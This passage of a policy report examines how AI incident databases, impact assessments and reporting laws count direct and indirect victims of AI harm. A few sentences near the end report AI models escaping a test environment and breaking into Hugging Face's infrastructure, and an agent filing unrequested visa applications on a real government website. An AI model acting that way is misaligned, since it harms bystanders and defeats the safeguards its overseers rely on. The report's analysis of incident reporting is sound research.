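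The taxonomy that Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues developed for AIAAIC defines victims more broadly, as individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. Annotators record both the type of harm and the stakeholders who suffered it. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) used 816 of these annotations, which experts made in March and April 2024. The harm types include "political and economic" and "societal and cultural". The nine stakeholder groups in the data are artists and content creators, business, the general public, government, investors, subjects, users, vulnerable groups and workers. Illustrators therefore have an obvious category, which they lacked in the CSET version. The taxonomy also has a group for the environment, but it was missing from the data Vei and colleagues received.

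### Ranking harm by who suffers it

Vei and colleagues wanted to rank types of harm without inventing numerical severities, so they ordered the stakeholder groups from least to most severe. Their illustrative order runs from artists, subjects, business and investors, through workers, users, vulnerable groups and government, to the general public. For each type of harm, they calculate each group's share of the annotations, plot the cumulative shares against the groups' ranks, and take the area under the curve as the score, called AIH.

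The score is in effect an average rank. With nine groups, a type of harm that falls entirely on the group in position *j* scores (2*j* − 1)/18, and a type that falls on several groups scores the weighted average. Harm only to subjects scores 0.17, and harm only to the general public scores 0.94. The score does not depend on how badly people were hurt or how many there were. If annotators put the woman in the deepfake under "subjects" and her mother under "general public", the mother's harm will score far higher than her daughter's.

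On this order, political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues tested the result by swapping randomly chosen neighbouring groups up to five times, and the ranking of harms hardly changed, so small disagreements about the order make little difference. Reversing the whole order, however, changes every score to one minus its old value, which moves financial and business harm to the top at 0.49 and political and economic harm to the bottom at 0.15. Vei and colleagues say that users can choose their own order, but then much of the answer depends on that choice. Someone who thinks a ruined reputation is worse than a mildly misled public would get a very different list of priorities from the same incidents.

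### Missing, unused and empty categories

Victims can go missing from a taxonomy for three different reasons, and the remedies have little in common.

The version of CSET's taxonomy for the AI Incident Database has no category for psychological harm, and none of these taxonomies has one for victims' relatives. Missing categories are the easiest problem to fix. MIT has already added psychological harm, and a language model can reclassify old incidents when the categories change, which was one of Mylius's reasons for automating classification.

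Sometimes annotators do not use a category that exists. In the AIAAIC annotations, "subjects" has few or no entries under almost every type of harm, although deepfakes and face-recognition errors are familiar kinds of incident. Annotators may have put those people under "vulnerable groups" or "users" instead. Clearer definitions and worked examples would help. Sometimes a whole taxonomy falls out of use. CSET applied the second edition of its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Software has eased the shortage of labour, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has now classified every incident in the AI Incident Database, but software can only classify what is in the reports.

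The rule for admitting incidents can also keep a category empty. The tracker has a category for financial loss and a domain for socioeconomic harm, but a slow fall in illustrators' fees is not an event, so it never reaches the classifier. Environmental damage is similar, because few single AI failures pollute anything, while data centres use electricity and water continuously. More categories or better annotators would not change this. Figures on these harms have to come from other sources, such as surveys and company data.

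Readers cannot tell whether a low number means minor harm, no reported harm, or harm outside what the database collects. This is even harder on MIT's scale, because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Separate labels for the three cases would prevent much of the confusion, and the environmental category could be labelled "outside what this database collects" today.

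## What do studies of recorded incidents show about who is harmed?

Several research teams have sorted the entries in incident databases by victim, and two of the larger studies contradict each other. One found that AI mostly hurts people who never interacted with the system, and the other found that it mostly hurts people who did. They disagree partly because they examined different kinds of AI, and probably also because they defined "interacting" differently.

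### Harm from generative AI

Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor, which is automated and uses a broader definition. Two researchers read each case and recorded the type of output, up to two harmed stakeholders, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. They trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and settled all disagreements by discussion. The paper gives no score for how often they disagreed.

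The coders chose from seven kinds of stakeholder. Three are "interacting" (individual end users, organisations that use the system, and its developers or deployers) and four are "non-interacting" (other individuals, other organisations, communities, and society). A party counts as interacting only if it engages with the system directly and intentionally. A company embarrassed by its own chatbot is therefore an interacting stakeholder, although it was not really harmed as a user. A job applicant rejected by screening software is non-interacting.

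Most of the incidents harmed non-interacting stakeholders. Individuals beyond the end user were harmed most often, followed by society and then individual end users. The paper charts these totals without giving the numbers, but its text allows a partial count. Of the 802 harms recorded, 178 were harms to autonomy, mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's own work or likeness, and all but one of these fell on individuals or organisations beyond the end user. Another 106 were political or economic harms, such as attempts to manipulate an election, and all but one of these fell on society. Counting only these two categories, roughly 35% to 57% of the incidents had a non-interacting victim, depending on how often both kinds of harm occurred in the same incident.

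Reputational harm was the only type of harm that tended to affect interacting stakeholders. It accounts for 80 of the 802 harms, and 58 of those 80 were a loss of confidence or trust.

The type of failure is related to who is harmed. Malicious use, which contributed to 198 incidents, and undisclosed or unwelcome use were the most common failures behind harm to stakeholders who did not interact with the system. For those who did, the most common was hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact. Hallucination was prevalent in the 219 incidents involving text, while malicious use was the most common failure for every other type of output. The finding that generative AI mostly harms non-users therefore applies largely to deepfakes and cloned voices, and less well to chatbots.

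Two coding rules may also have raised the share of non-users. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the scale of the stakeholder. For example, if a chatbot invented a scandal that embarrassed the journalist who printed it, defamed a councillor and misled a town, the coders would be most likely to drop the harm to the journalist, who is the only user.

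Under the other rule, coders assumed the worst when the reports did not establish whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, the coders treated the decision as a mistake that had caused the owner significant harm. The same rule would probably count a fake political video as having misled the public, even without evidence that anyone believed it. Allmendinger and colleagues, by contrast, instruct their coder to ignore harm that the articles describe only as possible.

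The sample also reflects what the databases accepted at the time. In 86 incidents, the failures included how developers collected or used data, for example by scraping the internet without people's consent. The people whose data they took are non-interacting. Some of these cases would no longer qualify under the AI Incident Database's 2026 rules, so a repeat of the study might find fewer non-interacting people.

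### The opposite result

In 2024 Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues published *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, which used language models to classify 639 incident reports by what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, it found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system. It also found that most harms were not malicious. Both studies found that autonomy harms were the most common type.

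The 639 reports cover many kinds of AI, and Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative systems harming different people from older ones. In support, they cite *Not My Voice!* (2024), by Wiebke Hutiri, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and Alice Xiang, which found that most harms from speech generators did not affect the person who interacted with one.

The speech study is weak support for a claim about generative AI in general. According to Li and colleagues, it annotated 35 incidents, and it did so to build a taxonomy. Even in a random sample of 35, a share of 60% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Speech generators are also unusually well suited to harming people other than the user, since impersonation requires another person to impersonate. The study has no comparison group of older systems.

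Still, the technology must explain part of the difference. Malicious use contributed to 40% of the generative AI incidents, and that figure does not depend on how anyone defines "interacting". A man whose voice a fraudster clones has not interacted with the cloning software under any reasonable definition, so a dataset with more deepfakes will contain more people who were harmed without interacting with the system.

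### Could the language models have got it wrong?

People coded one dataset and language models coded the other, so it is natural to suspect the models. They certainly make mistakes, but random mistakes can't produce a reversal this large. Suppose that the true share of incidents harming an interacting person is *p*, and that the model gives the wrong answer in a fraction *e* of cases, whichever the right answer is. The share it reports will then be

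*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

If *p* is 30% and *e* is 20%, the model's result is 38%. Errors move the result towards 50%, but not past it as long as the model is right more than half the time. The model could turn a minority into a vast majority only if it consistently misclassified one kind of victim as another.

A model might do that if its instructions were unclear about people whom a system scores or films. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers, but it covered only ten incidents, too few to rule out such a bias. Human coders could make the same error, which may be why the AIAAIC annotations contain so few "subjects".

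### What counts as interacting

The models may therefore have applied their categories quite accurately, if those categories were looser than the ones Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues' summary of the 2024 study does not include its definition of direct interaction. The table applies two possible rules to some typical victims. The strict rule counts only direct and intentional interaction, while the loose rule also counts being scored, filmed or hit by a system.

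| Person harmed | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Driver whose car crashes while steering itself | Interacting | Interacting |
| Patient given dangerous advice by a chatbot | Interacting | Interacting |
| Job applicant marked down by screening software | Non-interacting | Interacting |
| Shopper wrongly flagged as a thief by a face-recognition camera | Non-interacting | Interacting |
| Pedestrian hit by a driverless car | Non-interacting | Interacting |
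| Woman shown in a deepfake | Non-interacting | Non-interacting |
| Voter misled by a fake video | Non-interacting | Non-interacting |

The three people whose category depends on the rule were all harmed by older kinds of AI. The two victims of image and video generators count as non-interacting under both rules. The choice of rule therefore matters far more for a general collection of incidents than for a collection of deepfakes.

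In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents involving older systems, the victim was a driver or other user in 25, had been scored, filmed or struck by a system in 65, and had no contact with the system in 10. The strict rule counts only the users as interacting victims, which gives 25%. The loose rule also counts the people who were scored, filmed or struck, which gives 90%. Under the loose rule, generative AI would look completely different from older AI in whom it harms. That contrast would shrink or disappear under the strict rule, because older AI would also have harmed mostly non-users.

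The 2024 study may have used something like the loose rule. It found that autonomy harms were the most common and that most victims were interacting with the system. In older systems, the obvious autonomy harms, such as surveillance, wrongful discipline and loss of liberty, fall on the people a system watches or judges, and seldom on the police officer or manager who operates it. The two findings are easy to reconcile if the study counted those people as interacting with the system. This is weak evidence, because users can lose autonomy too, for instance to a manipulative chatbot, and older AI has also harmed many direct users. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names Tesla crashes among the typical cases in the AI Incident Database, and a crash can injure the driver.

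The most likely explanation is that both causes are at work. Deepfakes have added many victims who had no contact with a system, and describing victims as "interacting" with AI probably exaggerates how often older systems harmed their own users. Recoding both datasets with the same two questions would settle the matter: did this person choose to use the system, and did the system act on this person? A job applicant would be coded "no" on the first and "yes" on the second, and coders would not have to decide whether she had interacted with the system.

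Neither result can safely be applied to AI as a whole until someone does this, particularly since the mix of incidents keeps changing. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, image, voice and video generators account for around half of reported incidents, which adds bystander victims. But TIME reported in January 2026 that incidents from people's interaction with computers, including episodes of psychosis linked to ChatGPT, had increased in 2025, while reports of misinformation and discrimination had fallen. A sample drawn today might contain more user victims than the 499 incidents did.

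### Harm to children

Children are a useful test because they are often harmed by systems that other people chose. Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents covering every kind of AI. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The study included an incident if someone under 18 had plausibly been harmed or faced a credible risk of harm.

Two researchers coded the incidents. Before discussion, their agreement on harm categories in a random sample of 150 was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions, so the totals are approximate.

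At the individual level, the largest category was harm to representation, dignity and social identity (475 incidents), followed by psychological harm (409), autonomy (135), physical harm and health (85), and privacy (75). Another 40 incidents fell into six smaller categories, and the rest had no individual-level code.

Jiao and colleagues did not record whether the child had been using the AI system, but their harm types allow an estimate. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents (34%) and mostly involve images that someone else made or distributed. Psychological harm, which the codebook describes as arising from a child's interaction with AI, accounts for 31%. This suggests that children harmed as the subjects of images and children harmed as users appear in similar numbers. The estimate is rough because some generated abuse images may not depict any real child.

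Many of the remaining incidents raise the same problem as the job applicant's case. The autonomy category includes a teenager who was using a companion chatbot when it suggested that he kill his parents, and a student who was not using any AI system but was wrongly marked as a truant by face recognition. A researcher who counted the student as interacting with the camera would more easily find that a clear majority of victims were users.

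The study also reports that harm to one child often occurs alongside population-level harm. In some cases the connection is concrete, as when fake nude images of one girl circulate through a school and dozens of other children see them. But some of the connection comes from asking coders to record both kinds of harm. The largest population-level type is toxic content, with 467 incidents, and coders will usually give a sexualised image of a child one code for harm to the child and another for harm to everyone who might see it.

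The dataset also contains no child's own account. Every record comes through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and Jiao and colleagues call this a substantive gap. Allowing only one individual-level code per incident makes this worse. Only 36 of the 1,331 incidents are coded as emotional distress. Many of the other children had been sexualised, exploited or arrested and were surely distressed too, but the coders had already used the single code for what was done to them. If a girl in one of the fake images felt that losing her friends was the worst part, no one could learn this from the data.

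Jiao and colleagues suggest that future work record whether the harmed party was a child user, a child subject, a caregiver or an institution. This would separate bystanders from users and give parents their own category.

### Stakeholder labels in the OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor contains about 19,000 incidents and hazards, many more than any of these samples. But its stakeholder labels mostly describe the victim's role in society, so they are hard to compare with the other results.

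One entry in the OECD monitor concerns a Spanish political party that published an AI-generated image of a rival politician at a meeting, then withdrew it after publication. The politician threatened legal action. He is a clear bystander victim, because someone else used the system to depict him. The entry lists the harm as reputational and the affected stakeholder as "Government", a label that could also apply to a ministry that lost data to an AI-assisted cyberattack. Li and colleagues would presumably have recorded harm to an individual beyond the end user, and perhaps to society as well.

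Other labels are just as ambiguous. A "worker" may be the person operating an AI system or the person it monitors, and a "consumer" may have bought the product or received a scam call in a cloned voice. Adding up the labels can show which groups appear most often in news about AI harm, but not how many of the people harmed were users and how many were bystanders. The OECD also used a different method for detecting and categorising events before November 2024, so a rise in recorded harm to workers across that date, for example, could come from the change in method.

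These problems also affect research that uses the monitor. It supplied 86% of the child incidents studied by Jiao and colleagues, who warn that one platform or product can generate many entries, so their figures count reports rather than separate failures.

### What the counts cannot show

None of these studies can show how common a harm is, because the number of recorded incidents depends on how widely people use a system and how much press attention it gets. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tested this on driverless cars in California, where companies must report to the state. It inferred which phase of a six-phase cycle the risk was in, first from the AI Incident Database alone and then from the mandatory reports. Agreement between the two was 0.062 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Driverless cars are among the most closely watched AI systems,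 so the press record is unlikely to be more reliable for most other harms. The paper notes that there is no independent record of deepfakes to compare it with.

Each group's share of recorded victims is no more reliable than the totals if the press covers some victims more than others. Li and colleagues expect sensational and familiar incidents, such as deepfake impersonation, to be over-reported, and problems inside companies and AI use that people conceal to be under-reported. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found that developers and users report too little. Suppose deepfakes and private chatbot conversations each harm 1,000 people, and a database records one in ten of the deepfake victims but only one in a hundred of the chatbot users. It would list 100 non-users and 10 users, so non-users would make up 91% of recorded victims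 when their true share was half.

Actual chatbot use suggests that the distortion could be large. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimated that chatbots gave 4 million bad responses to users at risk of suicide or self-harm in one country in 2025. If even one in a thousand of those responses did lasting damage, that would be 4,000 user victims, compared with 499 incidents in the whole generative AI sample.

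Secondary victims, by contrast, are missing because nobody coded them separately, so their number is unknown even among the incidents the studies include. When a teenager dies after talking to a chatbot, a coder following Li and colleagues could enter only the teenager, as an end user, or could also enter his parents, as individuals beyond the end user. Entering the parents would add the case to those with a victim who had not interacted with the AI system. Li and colleagues coded only five harms as loss of life, so this choice could not have changed their overall result, but it would matter a great deal in a study of chatbot deaths. It may also matter to the families, since *From Incidents to Insights* found that the response to an incident depends partly on who was harmed.

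The databases rarely include gradual harm with no triggering event, which could affect the comparison between users and non-users. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided inferring long-term effects from single cases. For example, they coded a copyright dispute only as a dispute, though it might be part of a slow devaluation of human artists. They also suspect that some of the missing harms, including addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, fall largely on end users. If so, a full count would raise users' share of the harm, though nobody can yet estimate by how much.

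Whether a gradual harm such as addiction is recorded depends heavily on there being an event to report. Li and colleagues recorded addiction once among their 802 harms. Jiao and colleagues recorded addiction or compulsive use in 79 incidents, partly because they looked only at children and included AI other than generative AI. But they also drew on lawsuits and regulators' actions, and a lawsuit is a dated event that can be entered in a database. Adults whose chatbot use has slowly become compulsive, and who have not sued anyone, would appear in neither study.

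## Do impact assessments and reporting laws look beyond the user?

An impact assessment, unlike an incident database, could include an adult whose chatbot use has slowly become compulsive, along with his wife and children. Whether it lists them depends on which scheme the assessors follow and whether any law requires them to follow one.

### Who goes on the list

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a "high-risk" system. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring credit and dispatching ambulances. Canada's federal departments must fill in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate administrative decisions about people. HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Two other widely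 used schemes come from standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international guide to AI impact assessment, and the AI Risk Management Framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Scheme | Whose harm assessors describe | Numbers of people | Consulting affected people | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 27 | People and groups likely to be affected | Not required | Optional | Starts December 2027 |
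| Canada's assessment | Individuals, communities, ecosystems | Ratings instead of counts | Earns points | Binding on federal departments |
| HUDERIA | People whose rights are at risk, democracy, the rule of law | Part of judging severity | A main step | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Individuals, groups, societies | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Voluntary |
| NIST framework | People, communities, society, organisations, ecosystems | Magnitude of each impact | Recommended | Voluntary |

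All five cover people other than users. NIST's wording is the clearest because its definition of affected people includes those who are affected indirectly and may never interact with the system.

If the city in the ambulance example had assessed its call-ranking system under Article 27, it would have had to describe how and how often it would use the system, the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and its plans for dealing with any harm, including a way to complain. Patients would be among those listed, and their relatives could be, but nothing in the article prompts the city to think of relatives. The city would also not have to estimate how many patients a fault might delay. The Act's preamble suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not require it.

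Article 27 exempts many private companies. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A town council that screens job applicants with AI will have to consider the people it might wrongly reject, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software to fill similar jobs will not, even though it may reject far more people.

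The city may also be able to reuse a data protection impact assessment, which organisations must already write if they handle personal data in risky ways. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, lets them refer to that assessment, or copy parts of it, wherever it already meets an Article 27 requirement. But a data protection assessment concentrates on the people whose data a system processes, and a bereaved husband may have no data in the ambulance system. An assessor who copies the old list of people without adding to it is most likely to leave out those the new assessment was supposed to include.

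The score from Canada's questionnaire puts each system in one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels, such as outside review and more human involvement. Departments rate likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. They also state how long the effects would last and whether they could be reversed. The government's description of the levels refers to the well-being of communities as well as individuals, and the top level is for irreversible and perpetual effects. The assessment covers continuing harm unusually well, but its ratings mainly cover effects on the person a decision concerns. If software wrongly delays a woman's visa and she misses her daughter's wedding, a department would more readily consider the woman's loss than her daughter's.

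HUDERIA comes closest to including a count of the people affected. Assessors judge an impact's severity by how grave it would be, how hard it would be to undo and its *scope*, which includes how many people it would reach. The four main parts of HUDERIA are an analysis of context, engagement with the people affected, the assessment itself and a plan to reduce the risks. HUDERIA is voluntary, and so are the ISO and NIST documents unless a contract or another law requires them.

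In its framework, NIST tells organisations to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of impacts using evidence that includes public incident reports. Those reports miss many victims of slow or private harm, so even a careful organisation could overlook the same people.

### Who decides what an impact is

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues (2021) make a deeper objection in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. They argue that an "impact" is a construct that institutions build to stand in for the harm people experience, so that someone can measure it, compare it and hold an organisation responsible for it. They looked at older kinds of assessment, including environmental ones, and concluded that each field had developed its ideas of impact together with its ways of holding people to account. Officials tend to measure what somebody has the standing to demand, and those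 measurements in turn shape what people demand.

The ambulance service shows why the choice matters. Suppose it handles 30,000 calls a month and its assessment defines the impact as a change in average response time. The faulty weekend delays 3,000 patients by 20 minutes, which adds two minutes to the monthly average, and a manager might reasonably accept that. If the assessment instead counts urgent calls that wait more than 20 minutes, the same weekend looks like a serious failure. Both figures are accurate, but only the second draws attention to the three patients with lasting injuries, and neither includes their families.

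Whoever chooses what an impact assessment measures decides whose injuries it can detect. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues worry that developers and experts will choose impacts that are easy to measure but diverge from the harm people suffer. They propose giving affected communities a part in defining impacts, because those communities know things about the harm that engineers don't.

Impact assessments can still be useful despite this argument. Every count of harm needs a definition, and some proxies for harm are better than others, so assessors should publish their definitions and let affected people challenge them before the system goes live. Consultation also has limits. A city can invite patients' groups and trade unions to a meeting, but nobody represents the people who will each lose five cents to a billing error, and they have little reason to attend.

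The schemes' broad wording shows what assessors may include, but little research has tested whether completed assessments mention people other than users. The EU's scheme has not yet produced any mandatory assessments. When it does, organisations will send the results to a regulator, and public bodies will enter a summary in an EU database. Canadian departments already publish their completed questionnaires, so a researcher could check whether each one names anyone beyond the applicant and whether the department consulted them.

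### Why an assessment needs limits

The usual objection to broader assessments is that a forecast without limits cannot be completed or enforced. A hiring tool may affect an applicant, her partner, their children, the firm that would have employed her, the town where they would have lived, and so on. An assessor who has to consider everyone will either never finish or write vague remarks about society. A regulator can penalise a city for leaving patients off its list of affected people, but could hardly penalise one for failing to foresee that a patient's brother would lose his job while caring for her.

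The EU's 2026 amendments support part of this. The EU justified them by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Those delays had little to do with how many victims anyone had to consider, but they show how readily lawmakers postpone a duty that organisations find hard to carry out.

However, the reply only supports limiting the length of the list, which could still include people other than users. A template could set a fixed number of groups and require at least one entry each for people the system judges or strikes, their dependants, and the wider community, with a reason for any left blank. A city could complete it in an afternoon, and a regulator could check it in a few minutes.

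### Which duties apply now

The amendments moved the start date of the EU's rules for most high-risk systems, including Article 27, to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

If a bank starts using a credit-scoring system before December 2027, the new rules will cover the system only if its design later changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So a borrower treated unfairly by an older private system may never benefit from an Article 27 assessment.

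Article 73 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments do not list it among the postponed rules, but they do postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. On a plain reading, the reporting duty already applies, but the category of systems it covers will have no legal effect until December 2027.

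The EU AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI did so after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was a bystander to the test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

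The amendments have brought one new protection for bystanders into force. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that predictably do so because they lack adequate safeguards. The ban protects the person in the picture, whoever uses the software. But it doesn't create a record of victims, and Article 73 would not require an app's maker to report the people it harmed, because such an app is not ordinarily a high-risk system under the Act.

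### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list closely follows the OECD's definition, but it leaves out harm to communities.

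The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how officials expect to apply these words. It uses the but-for test, which is met if the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident. Causation is indirect if the incident leads to harm through a further step. The Commission's examples are a doctor who treats a patient wrongly after an AI system misreads a scan, a lender who refuses a loan after a scoring system marks a person as unreliable, a patient wrongly classed as low-risk, and job candidates discarded because of their gender or ethnicity.

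In these examples, the doctor, the lender or the employer operates the system and someone else is harmed. The EU's rule therefore routinely covers people other than the user, so it is odd that the Commission's reporting template concentrates on users, as Sidhu and colleagues found. But "indirectly" in the guidance refers to a human decision between the software and the injury, and none of the examples involves a relative.

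Like the OECD's definition, the wording could still include an indirect victim, such as a widow too depressed to work, because serious harm to health covers psychological illness that impairs a person's daily functioning. In practice, no official would need to decide whether she counts, since her husband's death would be enough to require a report. Under reporting laws generally, once one victim meets the threshold, the company has to report whether or not there are others, so deciding whether to report doesn't require a full count of victims.

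The threshold for health is lower than the word "serious" suggests, since it includes temporary impairment, an extended hospital stay, and unplanned treatment to prevent lasting damage. In the ambulance case, it would cover more than the three patients with lasting injuries, but most of the 3,000 would still fall outside it.

The Act does not require a breach of rights to be serious before it must be reported, but the Commission's draft limits reports to breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. A credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods would qualify, since the Commission gives it as an example, but refusing one woman a loan because of her surname probably would not. This rule favours harm spread over many people, whereas the AI Incident Database favours specific cases. The Commission argues that without such a filter, authorities would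 receive reports that need no action from them. That is a fair concern, but a company may not notice that a breach is widespread until it has recorded the individual cases.

Two other limits affect people who never use AI. The draft covers foreseeable misuse but excludes incidents that result from users' wrong and unexpected behaviour, so a provider may not have to report harm done by someone who uses a system in a way nobody anticipated. And when the high-risk system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires companies to report only breaches of rights. They report physical injuries under the separate rules for medical devices, so AI Act reports would not include patients hurt by an AI scanner.

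### Communities in the small print

The Act's list omits communities, but the Commission considers them when judging whether property damage is serious. It looks at the damage's effect on the livelihood or quality of life of "individuals or communities", the property's cultural significance and the effects on surrounding areas. If an AI-controlled pump floods a village hall, for example, officials can consider the hall's importance to the village.

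The Act also defines a *widespread infringement*, an unlawful act that harms the collective interests of people in several countries. The Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. The term does not widen the duty to report, although it seems to describe community harm. A widespread infringement has to be reported only if it is also a serious incident in the ordinary sense, and the deadline is then two days instead of 15. The deadline for a death is ten days.

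Damage to a single town would not qualify either. Depending on its kind, an infringement must either affect people living in at least two EU countries other than the one where it originated or the company is based, or be happening in at least three countries at the same time. If faulty software led the police in one city to stop so many innocent people that residents no longer reported crimes, the wrongful stops might be reportable as a large-scale breach of rights. The loss of trust would not be reportable on its own, however badly it damaged the city.

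### Laws built around catastrophes

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, starts from a different worry. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury
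- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

None of the four depends on whether the victims were users. Two require only one injured person, and the last requires no victim at all. But how the injury happened matters. Adam Raine's death, even if ChatGPT contributed to it, almost certainly would not qualify, because nobody had stolen the model and it had not escaped its developer's control.

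SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes diffuse harm more firmly. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon. Sixty deaths after sixty separate chatbot conversations would almost certainly not meet this definition, although they would bereave as many families as a single poisoning attack that killed sixty people and did meet it.

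The final version of New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators dropped a test that would have missed even more. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the Act concentrates on the developers of expensive models. They want companies that adapt and deploy models to report too, because a developer cannot see what happens after someone downloads an open model and runs it on a private computer. This would bring reporting closer to the people who are harmed.

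Recent US federal guidance on testing advanced AI agents focuses even less on victims. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards. Such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. In one episode, an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. The event is worth recording because a similar failure could be serious next time, but counting control incidents does not measure harm to people.

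This is a defensible purpose for a law. Regulators who want to prevent a catastrophe need to hear about near misses, which they could overlook among 10,000 reports of rude chatbots. But the resulting numbers are not a reliable record of who has suffered, because California could receive no reports for a year while AI systems harmed thousands of its residents.

### Letting affected people report

Almost all of these duties fall on companies, which can report only what they notice. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and that such incidents can be found only through reports from affected people. Automated monitoring has gaps even inside a company. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

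*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine other US industries collect incident reports and recommends collecting them from a wide range of people. In one emergency-room study it cites, health workers identified most new incidents, but patients and their families also helped to find some. Reports of pesticide harm come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments, because a pesticide can injure someone who eats the crop as well as the person who sprays it. AI reporting could benefit from a similar range of sources, since a doctor who sees several patients with the same chatbot-related delusion may spot a pattern that neither the patients nor the company would recognise.

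Reports from additional groups can add a lot of information even when the main reporting system works. Airlines and airports already report most collisions between aircraft and wildlife, but in one analysis that Wei and Heim describe, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the US database and further details on another 7%. Coverage of AI incidents is far worse, so reports from families and bystanders would probably add more.

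Some channels for reporting AI problems are open to people other than users. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to let users report problems, but the requirement doesn't cover non-users, such as someone a user has impersonated. In the EU, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, whether or not they used the system. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but ordinary residents are unlikely to know about some of these, such as the theft of a model's weights. NIST recommends that organisations give both users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes.

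Public reporting would bring duplicates, mistakes and complaints that have nothing to do with AI. Wei and Heim also warn that a system meant for learning works differently from one meant to hold companies responsible, because people who fear a fine will not report candidly. They suggest that separate systems may be needed. An engineer could then report a near miss in confidence, while a widow's complaint went to a regulator with the power to investigate.

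People also need to know that an AI system was involved. A rejected job applicant usually gets a short email and doesn't know whether a person or a program read her CV. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, but this rule has been postponed to December 2027. Until then, many of the people with the best reason to complain may not know it.

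## How do criminology and international courts decide who is an indirect victim?

Criminal justice officials had to decide whether a victim's relatives, rescuers and neighbours also count as victims long before AI incident databases existed. Most modern definitions draw on the UN General Assembly's 1985 declaration, which includes the direct victim's immediate family and dependants, as well as people harmed while helping a victim in distress or trying to prevent the crime. If a driverless taxi hit a cyclist in circumstances that amounted to a crime, a passer-by who broke her wrist pulling him clear would also be a victim.

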